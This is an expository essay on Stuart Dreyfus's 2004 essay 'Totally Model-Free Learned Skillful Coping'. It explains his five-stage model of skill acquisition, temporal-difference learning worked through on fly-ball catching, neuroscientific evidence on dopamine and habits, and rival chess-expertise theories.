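# Stuart Dreyfus's "Totally Model-Free Learned Skillful Coping" and his account of how experts learn

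## A learner driver: Stuart Dreyfus and the five stages of skill

"Totally Model-Free Learned Skillful Coping" is a short essay that the American applied mathematician Stuart Dreyfus published in June 2004 in the *Bulletin of Science, Technology & Society*. It is about how people become good at things, such as how someone who once had to think about every gear change comes to drive home without thinking about driving. Dreyfus called this ability skillful coping, meaning fast, fluent action in a familiar kind of situation, which people learn by experience and carry out without deliberating. He took his explanation from reinforcement learning, in which a learner uses the rewards that follow its actions to improve them. He argued that a brain could become expert this way without learning a model of its surroundings.

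Dreyfus came to the subject from the mathematics of planning. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, he programmed an early computer and wrote a textbook with the mathematician Richard Bellman. Dreyfus recounts in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming* that Bellman had become interested in multistage decision problems in the summer of 1949. In these problems each choice changes later choices, as a wrong turn early in a journey does. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, gives every position a value equal to the reward of the best next step plus the value of the position that step leads to. Anyone who has these values can choose one step at a time without comparing whole journeys. Dreyfus took a Harvard doctorate in 1964, became a professor of operations research (the use of mathematics to improve practical decisions) at Berkeley, and wrote or co-wrote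 three books on dynamic programming.

His brother Hubert (1929–2017) was a philosopher at Berkeley and a critic of artificial intelligence. In 1986 the two published *Mind over Machine*, which criticized the expert systems of the day. These programs consisted largely of rules, which their makers collected by asking experts how they did their work. The makers assumed that experts work by rules, and Dreyfus (2010) recalls in *Neuroscience and operations research* that the book's main purpose was to show that this was a mistake. In Stuart's own profession, the brothers approved of mathematical models for stock control and queueing, but doubted the models of business or public policy that analysts make by questioning experienced managers. In 2010 Dreyfus supported this doubt by arguing that a skilled person who has to account for a choice will probably make up a sophisticated version of the procedure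 he followed as a novice.

In 2004 Dreyfus published two consecutive papers on skill in the same journal issue. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) describes in five pages how performance changes from novice to expert, but does not explain what the brain is doing. The model-free essay, which takes up the next six pages, proposes a cause for these changes. The index entry for the five-stage paper also lists a third paper from that issue, by both brothers, on the model's ethical implications. When Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) restated the stages in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, they referred readers to the model-free essay for one point in particular, that experts often cannot explain why they do what they do.

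In the essay's title, "model" has the narrow sense of knowledge that predicts what a given action will lead to next and what reward it will bring. A driver with a model of a wet off-ramp could work out that hard braking would start a skid. A driver whose learning had been model-free would ease off the accelerator because that had gone well before, and might not know what hard braking would do. Dreyfus meant the phrase technically, as MaRDI's *Stuart E. Dreyfus*, a database listing of his publications, shows by including a machine learning paper with "totally model-free" in its title.

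A representation is something broader, an inner state that stands for something in the world and can be used when that thing is absent. A remembered map of the interchange is one, since the driver can consult it at home. In *Intelligence without representation*, Hubert Dreyfus (2002) held that learning and skillful action need no representations, a stronger claim than his brother's about models. Both men argued from phenomenology, the careful description of lived experience, which starts from the first-person view (Brey, 2001). For Stuart Dreyfus, it also included watching how novices and experts behave outside the laboratory.

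### From the speedometer to the foot that simply moves

Instruction usually starts with what Dreyfus calls context-free features, which a beginner can pick out without having the skill. A novice driver can read a speedometer on the first day, so the instructor tells her to shift into second gear when the needle points to 10. This rule fails when the road slopes upward or the car has a heavy load, because the engine then stalls if she shifts too soon. She also needs to know when the rule makes sense, and she can't learn that from the speedometer.

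With some practice she becomes an advanced beginner and starts to use the sound of the engine. She shifts up when the motor sounds as if it is racing and down when it sounds as if it is straining. Dreyfus calls this guidance a maxim rather than a rule because it is useless to anyone who has not learned to recognize the sound of a straining engine. No list of features captures that sound, but a few good examples can teach it. Rousse and Dreyfus give a more recent example of such a cue, the tilt of the head that shows a driver in the next lane is looking down at a phone.

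As the learner finds more and more things to notice, with no way to tell which of them matter at the moment, driving becomes exhausting. At the competent stage, she copes by choosing a plan, or what Dreyfus calls a perspective. This is a goal or sense of the situation that makes some features stand out and others recede. Leaving the freeway on a curved off-ramp, the competent driver attends to the car's speed and forgets about the gears. She considers the road surface and how pressed for time she is, and concludes that she is going too fast. She then has to decide whether to let up on the accelerator, take her foot off it or brake, and exactly when. A perspective can also be broader. In the 2021 chapter, a driver who has chosen the quickest route ignores the open sunroof until it rains, and pays attention to traffic lights and the number of lanes.

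The driver can't look up which perspective to choose in a manual, because there are more situations than anyone could list. She has to choose for herself, and she is to blame if she chooses badly. She is relieved if she gets round the curve and shaken if the car begins to skid.

The proficient driver recognizes a problem intuitively but still has to think about how to respond. As she approaches a curve on a rainy day, she feels "in the seat of one's pants" that the car is going dangerously fast. She must then decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator by some amount. Dreyfus has a sensible explanation for why seeing becomes intuitive before acting does. Drivers can see a situation in only a few ways but can respond in many, so a learner needs much more experience before she has tried enough responses in each kind of situation. Even so, the proficient driver is safer than the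 competent one, who spends extra time considering speed, banking and the pull of the curve before concluding that there is a problem.

For the expert the second decision goes too. Her foot lifts off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake, and she compares no alternatives. Dreyfus's account of this last step is that her brain has gradually split each class of similar-looking situations into smaller classes, each with its own response. Dreyfus (2014), in *System 0*, fills in the picture with the driver of a manual car who holds an attentive conversation while working through traffic and changing gear. ("System 0" is his later name for the brain system that he thinks responsible.)

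On this account, experts still think at times. Rousse and Dreyfus stress that their claim applies when things are going normally. One of their exceptions is an American driving in England, who must keep reminding herself that her practiced responses would turn her into oncoming traffic. In another paper, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus grant that experts deliberate when time permits, in order to improve their intuition rather than replace it.

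Dreyfus summarizes the stages in a table with four columns. One column covers components, which are the elements a learner can perceive, and another covers commitment, which is how immersed she is in what she is doing.

| Skill level | Components | Perspective | Decision | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Context-free | None | Analytic | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Context-free and situational | None | Analytic | Detached |
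| Competent | Context-free and situational | Chosen | Analytic | Detached understanding and deciding; involved outcome |
| Proficient | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Analytic | Involved understanding; detached deciding |
| Expert | Context-free and situational | Experienced | Intuitive | Involved |

A novice becomes an advanced beginner when she learns to perceive more of the situation, and nothing else changes at this step. When she becomes competent, she chooses a perspective and begins to care how that choice turns out. A proficient driver no longer has to choose her perspective, because it has become part of what she sees. Decisions remain analytic until she becomes an expert, so on this account a driver can have excellent intuitions about danger and still have to work out whether to brake.

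The 2004 paper contains no observations of learner drivers. If the example persuades, it is because readers who drive recognize themselves in it. The evidence behind the original model is in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), a report for the US Air Force. The brothers worked from performers' own descriptions of how a task had come to look different to them: an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, a psychologist's reports on chess players, and interviews with pilots. The report also uses the example of a language learner, but this isn't separate evidence. The brothers adapted it from the jazz findings because more readers would know what learning a language is like.

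They preferred such descriptions to experiments because, they argued, a laboratory removes the familiarity that skill depends on. In one study they cite, judges followed the published guidelines when psychologists tested them, but in court relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. In another, 24 people were given a logic puzzle in two forms. Twenty-two solved the version about stamps on envelopes, and seven solved the version about arbitrary symbols. This is good evidence that familiar material helps people reason, but it has no bearing on whether skill develops in five stages, or in these particular five.

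The model's reliance on what skilled people report is also awkward, because Dreyfus later came to believe that experts who explain themselves are mostly making it up. His 2014 chapter partly answers this problem by saying that an expert can report what stands out in a situation, even though she cannot explain why she sees it that way. If he is right, the pilots' and drivers' descriptions are usable evidence about their perspective but much weaker evidence about how they arrive at an action.

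### Why the learner has to care

Dreyfus argues in the five-stage paper that nobody gets past competence without emotional involvement. This is the paper's least obvious claim, and he knows it contradicts a long tradition, from the Stoics through Descartes, that recommends detachment to learners. His argument starts from the competent driver's choice of perspective. A novice whose car stalls can blame the rule, but a competent driver who chose to treat a curve as safe and then skidded can blame only herself, and she feels bad about it. Such feelings, good and bad, strengthen the perspectives that worked and inhibit the ones that failed. They gradually replace her rules with an ability to tell one situation from another. A learner who falls back on rules avoids the bad feelings but also fails to learn from them.

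Dreyfus considers the objection that the beginner should be passionate and the expert detached, the reverse of his account. He grants most of it, agreeing that keenness helps a beginner, but he thinks it helps only as motivation, because a beginner's job is to follow rules and gain experience. By involvement he means something narrower than enthusiasm or the wish to win. Involved learners take responsibility for their choices, even brood on them, and replay a performance step by step to let it sink in rather than to analyze it. He supports this last point only by saying that experience shows it.

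The paper's text and table do not quite match in how they describe the competent learner. In the text she is emotionally invested in the choice of perspective itself, but in the table she understands and decides with detachment and is involved only in the outcome. The two descriptions may be compatible if she chooses with detachment and then feels responsible for the choice. The difference matters for testing the claim, because beginners often care about results too.

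Dreyfus draws evidence from nursing. Patricia Benner, a nursing researcher, took up the model in a 1984 book. He reports her finding that trainees who do not stay emotionally involved, accepting the joy of a job well done and the remorse of mistakes, stop developing and eventually burn out trying to keep track of all the rules. *Using the Dreyfus model of skill acquisition* (Benner, 2009) draws on three studies of nurses that ran over 21 years. In one analysis, *From beginner to expert*, Benner, Tanner and Chesla (1992) studied 105 nurses from the intensive care units of eight hospitals. The nurses met in groups and told stories of actual cases from their practice, and the researchers observed a smaller number of them closely and interviewed them at length about their personal histories. From this material the researchers distinguished four levels of practice, starting from advanced beginner.

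Such stories are good evidence of what nurses notice at different levels and how they talk about their mistakes, and a questionnaire would miss most of this. But the stories cannot establish that involvement causes expertise. Nurses who are getting better may find more to care about, or a good ward with a patient mentor may produce both involvement and expertise. People also remember and retell the cases that moved them, which would make strong feeling look more important than it was. Benner and her colleagues set out to explain the Dreyfus model in critical care, so they were not looking for results that would favor a different set of levels or none. Replying to a critic in *A response by P. Benner to K. Cash*, Benner (1996) described her aim as articulating the knowledge in nursing practice to raise new questions. The method can do that, but it cannot prove Dreyfus's claim that involvement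 is "necessary" for expertise.

By 2014 he had given emotion a more exact role. He wrote that it provides the reward signal the brain needs in order to learn, and that it plays no part while the skill is in use. This makes the claim about involvement more plausible but weaker. Learning from results plainly requires some signal of success or failure, but this does not establish whether the signal has to come with remorse and a sense of responsibility.

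### Different stages, different causes

The stages differ between versions of the model. The 1980 report lists novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery, with no advanced beginner. Its competent pilot, who can recognize a dangerous crab angle when he sees one, is at the level Dreyfus later called advanced beginner. Its proficiency stage covers much of what he later divided into competence and proficiency.

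In 1980 the brothers derived the five stages from four mental functions: what the learner recollects, how he recognizes a situation, how he decides, and whether he monitors himself. Each function had a primitive and a sophisticated form, and each changed only after the one before it, which allowed five combinations and so five stages. Emotion was not one of the functions. The 2004 table no longer follows this scheme, because perspective has three values and commitment changes by degrees, so the number five rests only on the description of the stages.

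Mastery has not always been on the list of stages, and its meaning has changed. In 1980 it meant moments of complete absorption in which an expert surpasses his usual level, and the brothers said that it involved no higher mental capacity than expertise. It is missing from the 2004 list. The web page *Skill Acquisition Models* records a researcher's complaint, from January 2020, that it should never have been removed, and his plan to ask Dreyfus for a version with six stages. The 2021 chapter has six, with mastery at the top, but masters are now experts who are dissatisfied with what normally works and will risk getting worse for a time to find something better, like the high jumper Dick Fosbury, who went over the bar backwards. Rousse and Dreyfus still describe the moments of absorption but expressly decline to count them as a stage. They also allow that a performer may move up and down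 the stages within a single performance. This suggests that the stages are useful marks along a gradual change, and that placing them took a good deal of judgment.

The brothers also changed their minds about what produces the expert's intuition. In 1986 they conjectured, "with trepidation" as Dreyfus put it in 2010, that the brain stores many situations it has handled successfully, finds one that resembles the present, and uses it to decide. On a wet off-ramp, for example, a driver's brain would retrieve an earlier wet off-ramp. Dreyfus later conceded that this was close to the pattern-recognition theory of Herbert Simon, the psychologist and AI pioneer whose view of expertise he opposed. Unlike Simon, the brothers wanted the match to be holistic, a likeness between whole situations.

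They soon gave this up for neural networks, which consist of simple units and learn by changing the strength of the connections between them. In a 1988 essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrasted this attempt to model the brain with the older attempt to represent the world in symbols. In 1992 they explained that a network adjusts itself until it maps situations into actions, without being given rules from a theory of the domain. On this view, each earlier off-ramp has changed the same connections, and the driver's response comes from the combined changes rather than from separate memories of each off-ramp.

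The brothers made this change in the paperback of *Mind over Machine*, replacing "pattern recognition" with "discrimination and association". Dreyfus dates the paperback to 1998 in his 2010 article, but to 1988 in a fuller note in his 2014 chapter. According to that note, the publisher reprinted the 1986 text by mistake in 2000 and the brothers got the error corrected only in 2010, so new copies sold in those ten years contained an explanation they had abandoned.

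In 2004, reinforcement learning filled a gap that the networks had left. In the 1992 description, the person who builds the network also provides its training examples. But nobody gives a learner driver the correct pedal pressure for every wet curve, so she tries something and finds out how it went. In Dreyfus's 2010 version of reinforcement learning, one part of the brain learns to predict future reward while another learns to choose actions. He concluded that it was no longer necessary to assume a library of remembered successes.

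The description of the driver stayed the same through all three explanations: she feels the speed and her foot moves. It fits each of them, but it also fits the view the brothers most wanted to defeat, that experts reason unconsciously with shortcuts and compiled rules. Dreyfus admitted in 2010 that the 1986 book had offered no convincing refutation of that view. A driver who doesn't notice herself calculating can't rule out that her brain calculated, so the case for a model-free brain has to rest on whether model-free learning could produce the skill and on signs that brains learn that way.

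## Catching a fly ball: how a skill could be learned without a model

When a batter hits a ball high into the outfield, a fielder has a few seconds to get to where it will come down. In 2014 Dreyfus used the outfielder to explain how an expert gets there without calculating the landing point from the ball's speed and direction, though a fielder could in principle do this. The angle at which he sees the ball and the speed and direction of his own running stand out to the expert. He has learned from experience how to adjust his running to them, and if he keeps adjusting he reaches the ball without his brain needing to calculate where or when it will land.

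Dreyfus's explanation of how this skill is learned comes from the same 2014 chapter and from his 2010 article. In 2010 he cited the model-free essay for the claim that findings in neuroscience had come to count against the theory of remembered cases, so the general argument goes back to 2004, though some details may not.

### Steering by the angle of the ball

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that the viewing angle alone could guide a fielder. Suppose a ball flies straight toward him at 20 meters a second, stays up for four seconds and meets no air resistance. The tangent of the angle at which he looks up at the ball is its height divided by its horizontal distance from him. The table shows how the tangent grows for a fielder standing still in one of three places.

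| Seconds after the hit | At the landing point | 10 meters too far back | 10 meters too far forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

For a fielder standing where the ball will land, the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from him grows by the same amount every second. At time t the height is ½gt(T − t) and the distance is v(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, T is the length of the flight and v is the ball's horizontal speed, so the ratio is gt/2v. The ratio's growth slows if the fielder is too far back and speeds up if he is too far forward. He can reach the ball by running in when the growth slows and back when it speeds up, without knowing the ball's speed or where it will land. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

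Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, compared optical acceleration cancellation with two other theories, one that fielders predict the ball's path and one that they run so that the ball seems to travel along a straight line. All three theories predict successful catches and similar running paths, so ordinary catches can't show which is right. The researchers changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight to tell them apart. Players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space forty feet square, chasing balls that sometimes flew in physically impossible ways (*How to Catch a Fly Ball*, Brown Alumni Magazine, 2010). Their movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation and neither of the other theories. Warren told Brown University (2010) that this went against popular theories in which people carry a model of the world and its physical laws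 in their heads. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite further studies in which fielders kept to the strategy even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolas.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a fielder works out the landing point early and runs to it, but weaker evidence against the idea that the brain makes short-range predictions and keeps revising them. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, pointed out that earlier studies of Chapman's strategy had ignored the catcher's own acceleration and the delay between seeing and moving. Because of this delay, a fielder reacts to where the ball was a moment ago, and prediction is one way to compensate.

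The experiment was also about how people catch, not how they learned to. Warren said catching is clearly a skill "you have to learn". A fielder might run without a model but still have needed one to learn which way of running works.

### Which step was to blame

A beginner who misses a fly ball has made dozens of small choices while chasing it, and he cannot tell from the miss which of them was wrong. He may have started forward when he should have gone back, and then run perfectly. If he became less inclined to repeat all those choices, he would unlearn the good ones along with the bad. Dreyfus calls this the blame assignment problem and says it held up research on learning machines until the late 1980s.

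The values in Bellman's dynamic programming would solve it. In symbols, the value of a situation s is:

V(s) = the largest value, over all possible actions, of r + V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation the action leads to. A learner who had these values could spot a bad step at once, because it takes him from a high-value situation to a low-value one. But to calculate the values by Bellman's method, he must know r and s′ for every action he might take, and that knowledge is a model.

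In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published a way to estimate the values from experience, temporal difference reinforcement learning (TDRL). Dreyfus adopted a version in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward still to come. At each step the actor proposes an action, and the learner carries out a slightly altered version of it, since he would otherwise never discover anything better. He then observes the reward and the new situation, and the critic compares what it now expects with what it expected a moment ago. The difference is the temporal difference error, δ:

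δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

The critic corrects its earlier estimate by a fraction α of this error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The actor uses the same δ. A positive δ makes the action more likely the next time the learner is in that situation, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

Dreyfus suggests giving a simulated fielder a reward of 1 if he is close to the ball when it comes down and 0 if he is not, so a value can be read roughly as the chance of a catch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that α is 0.1 and the critic's estimate for situation A, where the ball is climbing quickly, is 0.2. The fielder steps back and reaches situation B, valued at 0.5. He has had no reward yet, so δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The value of A rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.23, and stepping back from A becomes more likely.

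On a later ball he is in A again and tries a step forward, which takes him to situation C, with a value of only 0.1. Since δ = 0.1 − 0.23 = −0.13, the value of A falls to 0.217 and he becomes less likely to step forward from A, even before he misses the ball.

The values of B and C come from experience too. If the fielder goes on from B to make the catch, δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and B rises to 0.55. The next time he steps from A to B, δ is 0.55 − 0.217 = 0.333, and A rises to about 0.25. The effect of a catch so spreads back to earlier and earlier steps, without the fielder having to remember and review the whole run.

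Dreyfus's 2010 article describes the comparison in the usual order, but in 2014 he subtracted the new estimate from the old, so a pleasant surprise has a negative sign. The learning is the same either way, as long as the adjustments match the sign convention.

At A, a fielder with a model would have known that a step back leads to B and a step forward leads to C. He could have compared 0.5 with 0.1 and chosen correctly without ever trying the step forward. The model-free fielder had to try both. Afterward he has an estimate for A and a stronger inclination to step back, but he still doesn't know what either step leads to. The conference paper *Two stochastic dynamic programming problems by model-free actor-critic recurrent-network learning* (Mizutani and Dreyfus, July 2004) describes this kind of learner. The learner can observe its current state completely but has no access to the rules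 that produce the reward and the next state. A computer simulation of a fly ball contains equations for the ball's flight, but it uses them only to move the ball and doesn't make them available to the learner.

Real outfielders face a continuous range of positions, speeds and angles, far too many for a list of values. Simulations of such problems therefore use neural networks instead of a list, and δ adjusts the strength of their connections. Dreyfus grants that this kind of learning may settle on a technique that no small change would improve, even though a quite different one would be better. He doesn't think this counts against it as a theory of how people learn, since people are rarely optimal either.

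The critic also has some appeal as an account of experience. In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Hubert Dreyfus cites a 1998 simulation by Eiji Mizutani and Stuart Dreyfus in which the learner starts with a goal and reports of success and failure, and gradually develops the equivalent of a sense of how it is doing at each moment. Hubert took this to show that the learner no longer needs to represent the goal, which is a further claim.

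A model-free learner still makes predictions, but its critic predicts only reward, while a model also predicts the next situation. Dreyfus blurs this distinction in a list of speculations at the end of his 2014 chapter, where he suggests that an expert can also learn, in a model-free way, to predict "how the current situation will evolve". If those predictions depend on what the expert does next, researchers in reinforcement learning call them a model, and "totally model-free" would exclude much less than it seems to.

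### When the catch is out of reach

Dreyfus says that when a ball is hit too well to catch, the perspective of a fielder with experience of such balls changes automatically. While he was chasing the ball, the outfield wall, the runners on base, the score and the inning were in the background. Now they stand out, and he starts doing something quite different, such as getting ready to play the ball off the wall and throw it in.

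In 2010 Dreyfus explained a change of perspective as gating, in which the brain gives more weight to some stimuli and less to others. Neuroscientists usually describe a change in gating as a change of goal or rule. A skilled person has to learn which perspective will bring the most reward in a given situation and when to switch to another. In 2014 Dreyfus located gating in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which he thought adjusts incoming signals before they reach the areas that select an action.

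Dreyfus himself says that TDRL covers only decisions made under a fixed perspective. Situations A, B and C are situations for someone trying to make a catch, and they don't include the wall. Some other process has to determine when they stop being relevant. Dreyfus admits that, as far as he knew, nobody had "explained in detail how perspective interacts with other neural systems" to produce a sequence of actions. He still classes the fielder's behavior in the whole episode as model-free.

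Dreyfus could be right that the fielder changes perspective without using a model. When the ball is going over the fielder's head, the critic's estimate of the chance of a catch drops toward zero, and that drop could trigger the change. A learner could also treat a change of perspective as another action with its own value, which is roughly how hierarchical reinforcement learning works. Dreyfus welcomed early research along these lines in 2010. But the fielder might equally change perspective because he foresees that the ball will carry to the wall, which would require a model. Dreyfus gives an algorithm for how the fielder learns to run but only describes the change of perspective.

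### A backgammon program and the basal ganglia

Dreyfus cites TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM that learned backgammon by playing against itself, as evidence that the method can produce real expertise. He reports that it came to play as well as the best players in the world. Because backgammon depends on dice, this is impressive evidence that a learner can acquire good values in an uncertain world just by acting in it. It is weaker evidence for skill without a model, because TD-Gammon had no separate actor and used the rules of the game, which Tesauro had built in. On each turn, it estimated the value of the position that each legal move would produce and chose the best. An outfielder who worked like this would have to know where every step would take him.

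The evidence that brains learn this way centers on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex. Andrew Barto, who helped develop the algorithm, speculated in 1995 that they might carry out something like it. Two years later, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it to explain recordings from cells that release dopamine. These cells fire when a monkey receives unexpected juice. Once the monkey has learned that a signal comes before the juice, they fire at the signal instead. If no juice follows, their firing drops at the moment the juice was due.

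Dreyfus describes dopamine as the brain's reward signal, but a cell that signaled reward would have kept firing at the juice. The recorded cells behave more like δ, which is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. This fits his theory better, because the actor and the critic both need δ. DeepMind (2020) extended the idea with evidence that different dopamine cells reflect more or less optimistic predictions, so that together they cover a range of possible rewards. *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an essay on the brain's short bursts of dopamine, disagrees that dopamine carries δ. It proposes that separate circuits learn directly to predict upcoming reward, and that no part of the brain does temporal difference learning. Even if dopamine does carry δ, the error shows only that the brain had an expectation, which it could have formed by using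 a model.

Dreyfus also cites evidence from neurological patients. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire reported that people with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed text rapidly, though they could not remember the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which damages the dopamine supply to the basal ganglia, instead lose skills while their memory for facts and events remains intact. Dreyfus concludes that skill depends on procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, rather than on a store of remembered cases.

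The amnesia result is strong evidence that people can acquire a skill without remembering practicing it, so it counts against the brothers' 1986 theory, at least if the remembered situations were conscious memories. The evidence from Parkinson's disease is harder to interpret because the disease impairs movement and motivation generally, and a patient may be unable to perform a skill he has not forgotten. Neither result shows that procedural learning is model-free. Many researchers who study movement think the cerebellum learns to predict the results of the brain's commands to the muscles, and people are no more aware of this learning than of changes in their basal ganglia. The outfielder could therefore have such a model without being able to describe it.

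### Food that has lost its value

The standard test of whether an animal uses a model is to make a reward less attractive after the animal has learned to work for it. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the lever. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If the rat knows that the lever produces that food, it can stop pressing at once. If its learning was model-free, it should press as before, because the value it attaches to pressing can change only when it presses and gets a worse result than it expected. Rats tend to stop after moderate training but often keep pressing after very long training.

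*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explained both results by proposing that the brain has two controllers. One uses a model to look ahead, the other uses stored values, and whichever is more reliable at the time controls behavior. A little experience is enough to learn what a lever does, so the model is more reliable early on. Stored values take far more experience to become reliable, but using them is then quick and takes little computation.

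This matches the order of Dreyfus's stages, in which deliberation comes before direct response. But it fits poorly with the "totally" in his title, because the learner has a model for much of the learning process. It also makes model-free behavior look less like expertise, since the overtrained rat is working for food it does not want. Dreyfus replies that neuroscientists reserve the word "habit" for behavior without a perspective, and that most of their animal research concerns habits, whereas a skilled person always acts under a perspective. The distinction is fair, but it weakens his own evidence, much of which comes from the same kind of research.

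The spoiled food example has a parallel in baseball. In the last inning of a tied game, with the winning run on third base and fewer than two outs, an outfielder may do better to let a deep foul ball drop, because if he catches it, the runner can leave third base after the catch and score. A fielder who has been through this before may have learned what Dreyfus would call a perspective for it. One who has not, and lets the ball drop because he sees what would follow, is using a model. Dreyfus would not deny this, since he says that the procedural system is not designed to cope immediately with changes that make its training inappropriate, and that other systems must then take over. It remains in dispute how much of an expert's performance is like the foul ball rather than the routine catch.

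Kool et al. (2018) review research in which the two controllers compete, with the benefits of planning weighed against the effort it takes, and research in which they cooperate. They can cooperate when a learner practices in imagination. A fielder could use a model to replay a missed ball with a different first step, then use the imagined result to adjust his stored values. On the field he would respond directly, as Dreyfus describes, but part of his skill would have come from a model. The replaying that Dreyfus asks of learners could work the same way if they also imagine what they might have done instead.

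Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) raise a different objection in *Habits without Values*, arguing that habits do not depend on stored values. In their theory, an action becomes habitual because the animal has repeated it, whether or not it brought a reward. Only the goal-directed system, which uses a model, takes reward into account. If this is right, an outfielder could run fluently without a critic, but he would first have needed a model to pick out the movements worth repeating. Dreyfus's description of the expert would still hold, but not his claim that the expert learned without a model.

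A fielder who runs so that his viewing angle to the ball grows steadily may have no model of the ball's flight, or he may have a very good one. In *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies*, Belousov and colleagues (2016) calculated the best way to run for a simulated catcher who had imperfect vision and a model of the ball's flight. When he had enough time to keep watching the ball, the best way to run matched the known rules of thumb, including keeping the viewing angle growing steadily. When his reactions were slow for the time available, he did better to predict the ball's flight. An experimenter might test whether real players use a model by telling them in virtual reality that the next ball will fly under weaker gravity, then watching their first few steps. Players whose skill was entirely model-free could not use this information until they had chased some of the new balls.

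## A chess master's fast move: intuition, stored patterns or search

The Dreyfus brothers once asked Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. International master is one rank below grandmaster. During the games Kaplan heard about one number a second and had to add them as fast as he could. Dreyfus reports in the five-stage paper of 2004 that Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games. He thinks the adding fully occupied Kaplan's analytical mind and left him no time to see problems or make plans, yet Kaplan's play stayed fluid. Dreyfus compares this to a politician in a receiving line, who could greet people while adding numbers even though no face ever looks exactly as it did before.

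The experiment makes it believable that a strong player can find good moves with very little calculation. It can't show how much calculation would have helped, because Dreyfus gives no scores or ratings, and no results for games Kaplan played without adding numbers. Under the standard rating system, a player rated 100 points above his opponent should score about 64 percent. If that was the gap and Kaplan took 11 points from 20 games, he won more than half the points but fewer than the 13 he could normally expect. Dreyfus also doesn't say how accurately Kaplan added, so Kaplan may have neglected the sums at critical moments.

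In the 1990s Trevor Robbins and colleagues ran controlled experiments with many more players and found that they chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. Dreyfus could answer that the experiments used tactical positions, which require more calculation than most. But nearly every game between masters includes such positions.

Fast chess draws on most of what makes a player strong. Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results at about five seconds a move share 81 percent of their variance with ratings from ordinary chess, where players have about three minutes a move. But this only compares players with one another, and all of them could play worse in fast games and still finish in the same order. Other researchers have found that even grandmasters play worse with less time, though still well. Montero (2018), in *Chess and the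 conscious mind*, argues from two small studies and players' own reports that people deliberate consciously even when each side has one minute for the whole game.

Kaplan and his opponent also do not fit neatly into Dreyfus's stages. In 2004 Dreyfus classed a master as proficient and only a grandmaster as an expert. By that classification, Kaplan's opponent should have needed to calculate his moves, but he too was playing at five seconds a move.

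### Patterns that suggest moves

The main rival account goes back to a 1973 paper by the psychologist William Chase and Herbert Simon. They made famous a kind of experiment in which players look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. Masters do this almost perfectly, and weaker players do much worse. When the experimenter scatters the pieces at random, masters keep only a small advantage.

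Chase and Simon thought that a master can hold no more items in short-term memory than anyone else, but that his items are bigger because each is a familiar group of pieces, which they called a chunk. They suggested that a chunk can bring a move to mind, as when a certain arrangement of pawns around the enemy king makes a player consider sacrificing a bishop. As he looks ahead, he recognizes more chunks in each position he imagines, and these suggest more moves. On this theory, recognition guides a player's search and sometimes makes it unnecessary.

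The Dreyfus brothers objected that a board contains several chunks, so several moves will come to mind, and Chase and Simon had not explained how the player picks one. They also thought that an expert takes in the position as a whole, and that a group of pieces means little apart from the rest of it. Fernand Gobet, a psychologist and chess master, worked with Simon on a revised theory that partly answers the second objection. In template theory, a chunk that recurs in slightly different forms becomes a template, which has a fixed core and slots for the details that vary, such as the square one pawn stands on. A template can cover much of the board. Forming a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes a quarter of a second, so a master can quickly take in a new position of a familiar type. CHREST, a program based on the theory, learned its own patterns from master games.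 Its simulated eye fixations averaged 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters.

To answer the objection about picking a move, Gobet and Peter Jansen wrote another program, CHUMP, which chooses a move by tallying votes from the patterns it recognizes. It could play without looking ahead, but only at a low level. It did better in positions that called for general judgment than in tactical ones. So a program can use patterns to select a move, but the patterns CHUMP had learned were not enough for strong play.

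Dreyfus replied in 2014 that Chase and Simon had studied how players rebuild positions, not how they play chess. He called their suggestion about finding good moves speculation and noted that it takes up two pages of a 65-page paper. He accepted that chunks probably explain how players rebuild positions, but said that people don't develop this skill over years of practice, as they do master play.

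Dreyfus is right about the evidence from 1973. A master could recognize a pawn formation without that recognition causing his move. But masters' lack of practice at rebuilding positions also counts against him. If they can do it without practice, they must have learned the patterns from playing and studying chess, and it would be odd if they then didn't use them when choosing moves. Dreyfus's chapter also leaves out CHUMP, which Gobet and Jansen had described twenty years earlier and which does choose moves.

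Dreyfus places chunks in the memory for facts and events, which people can consciously recall. In template theory, however, players learn chunks without trying to and recognize them without noticing. Both sides therefore believe that practice gives the master an unconscious link between what he sees and what he does, but they disagree about whether that link has separable parts. Masters' small advantage on random boards suggests that it does. A few familiar groups will turn up by chance, and a player who responded only to whole positions could not use them. This counts against the brothers' talk of wholes, but less against Dreyfus's neural networks, which could also respond to fragments.

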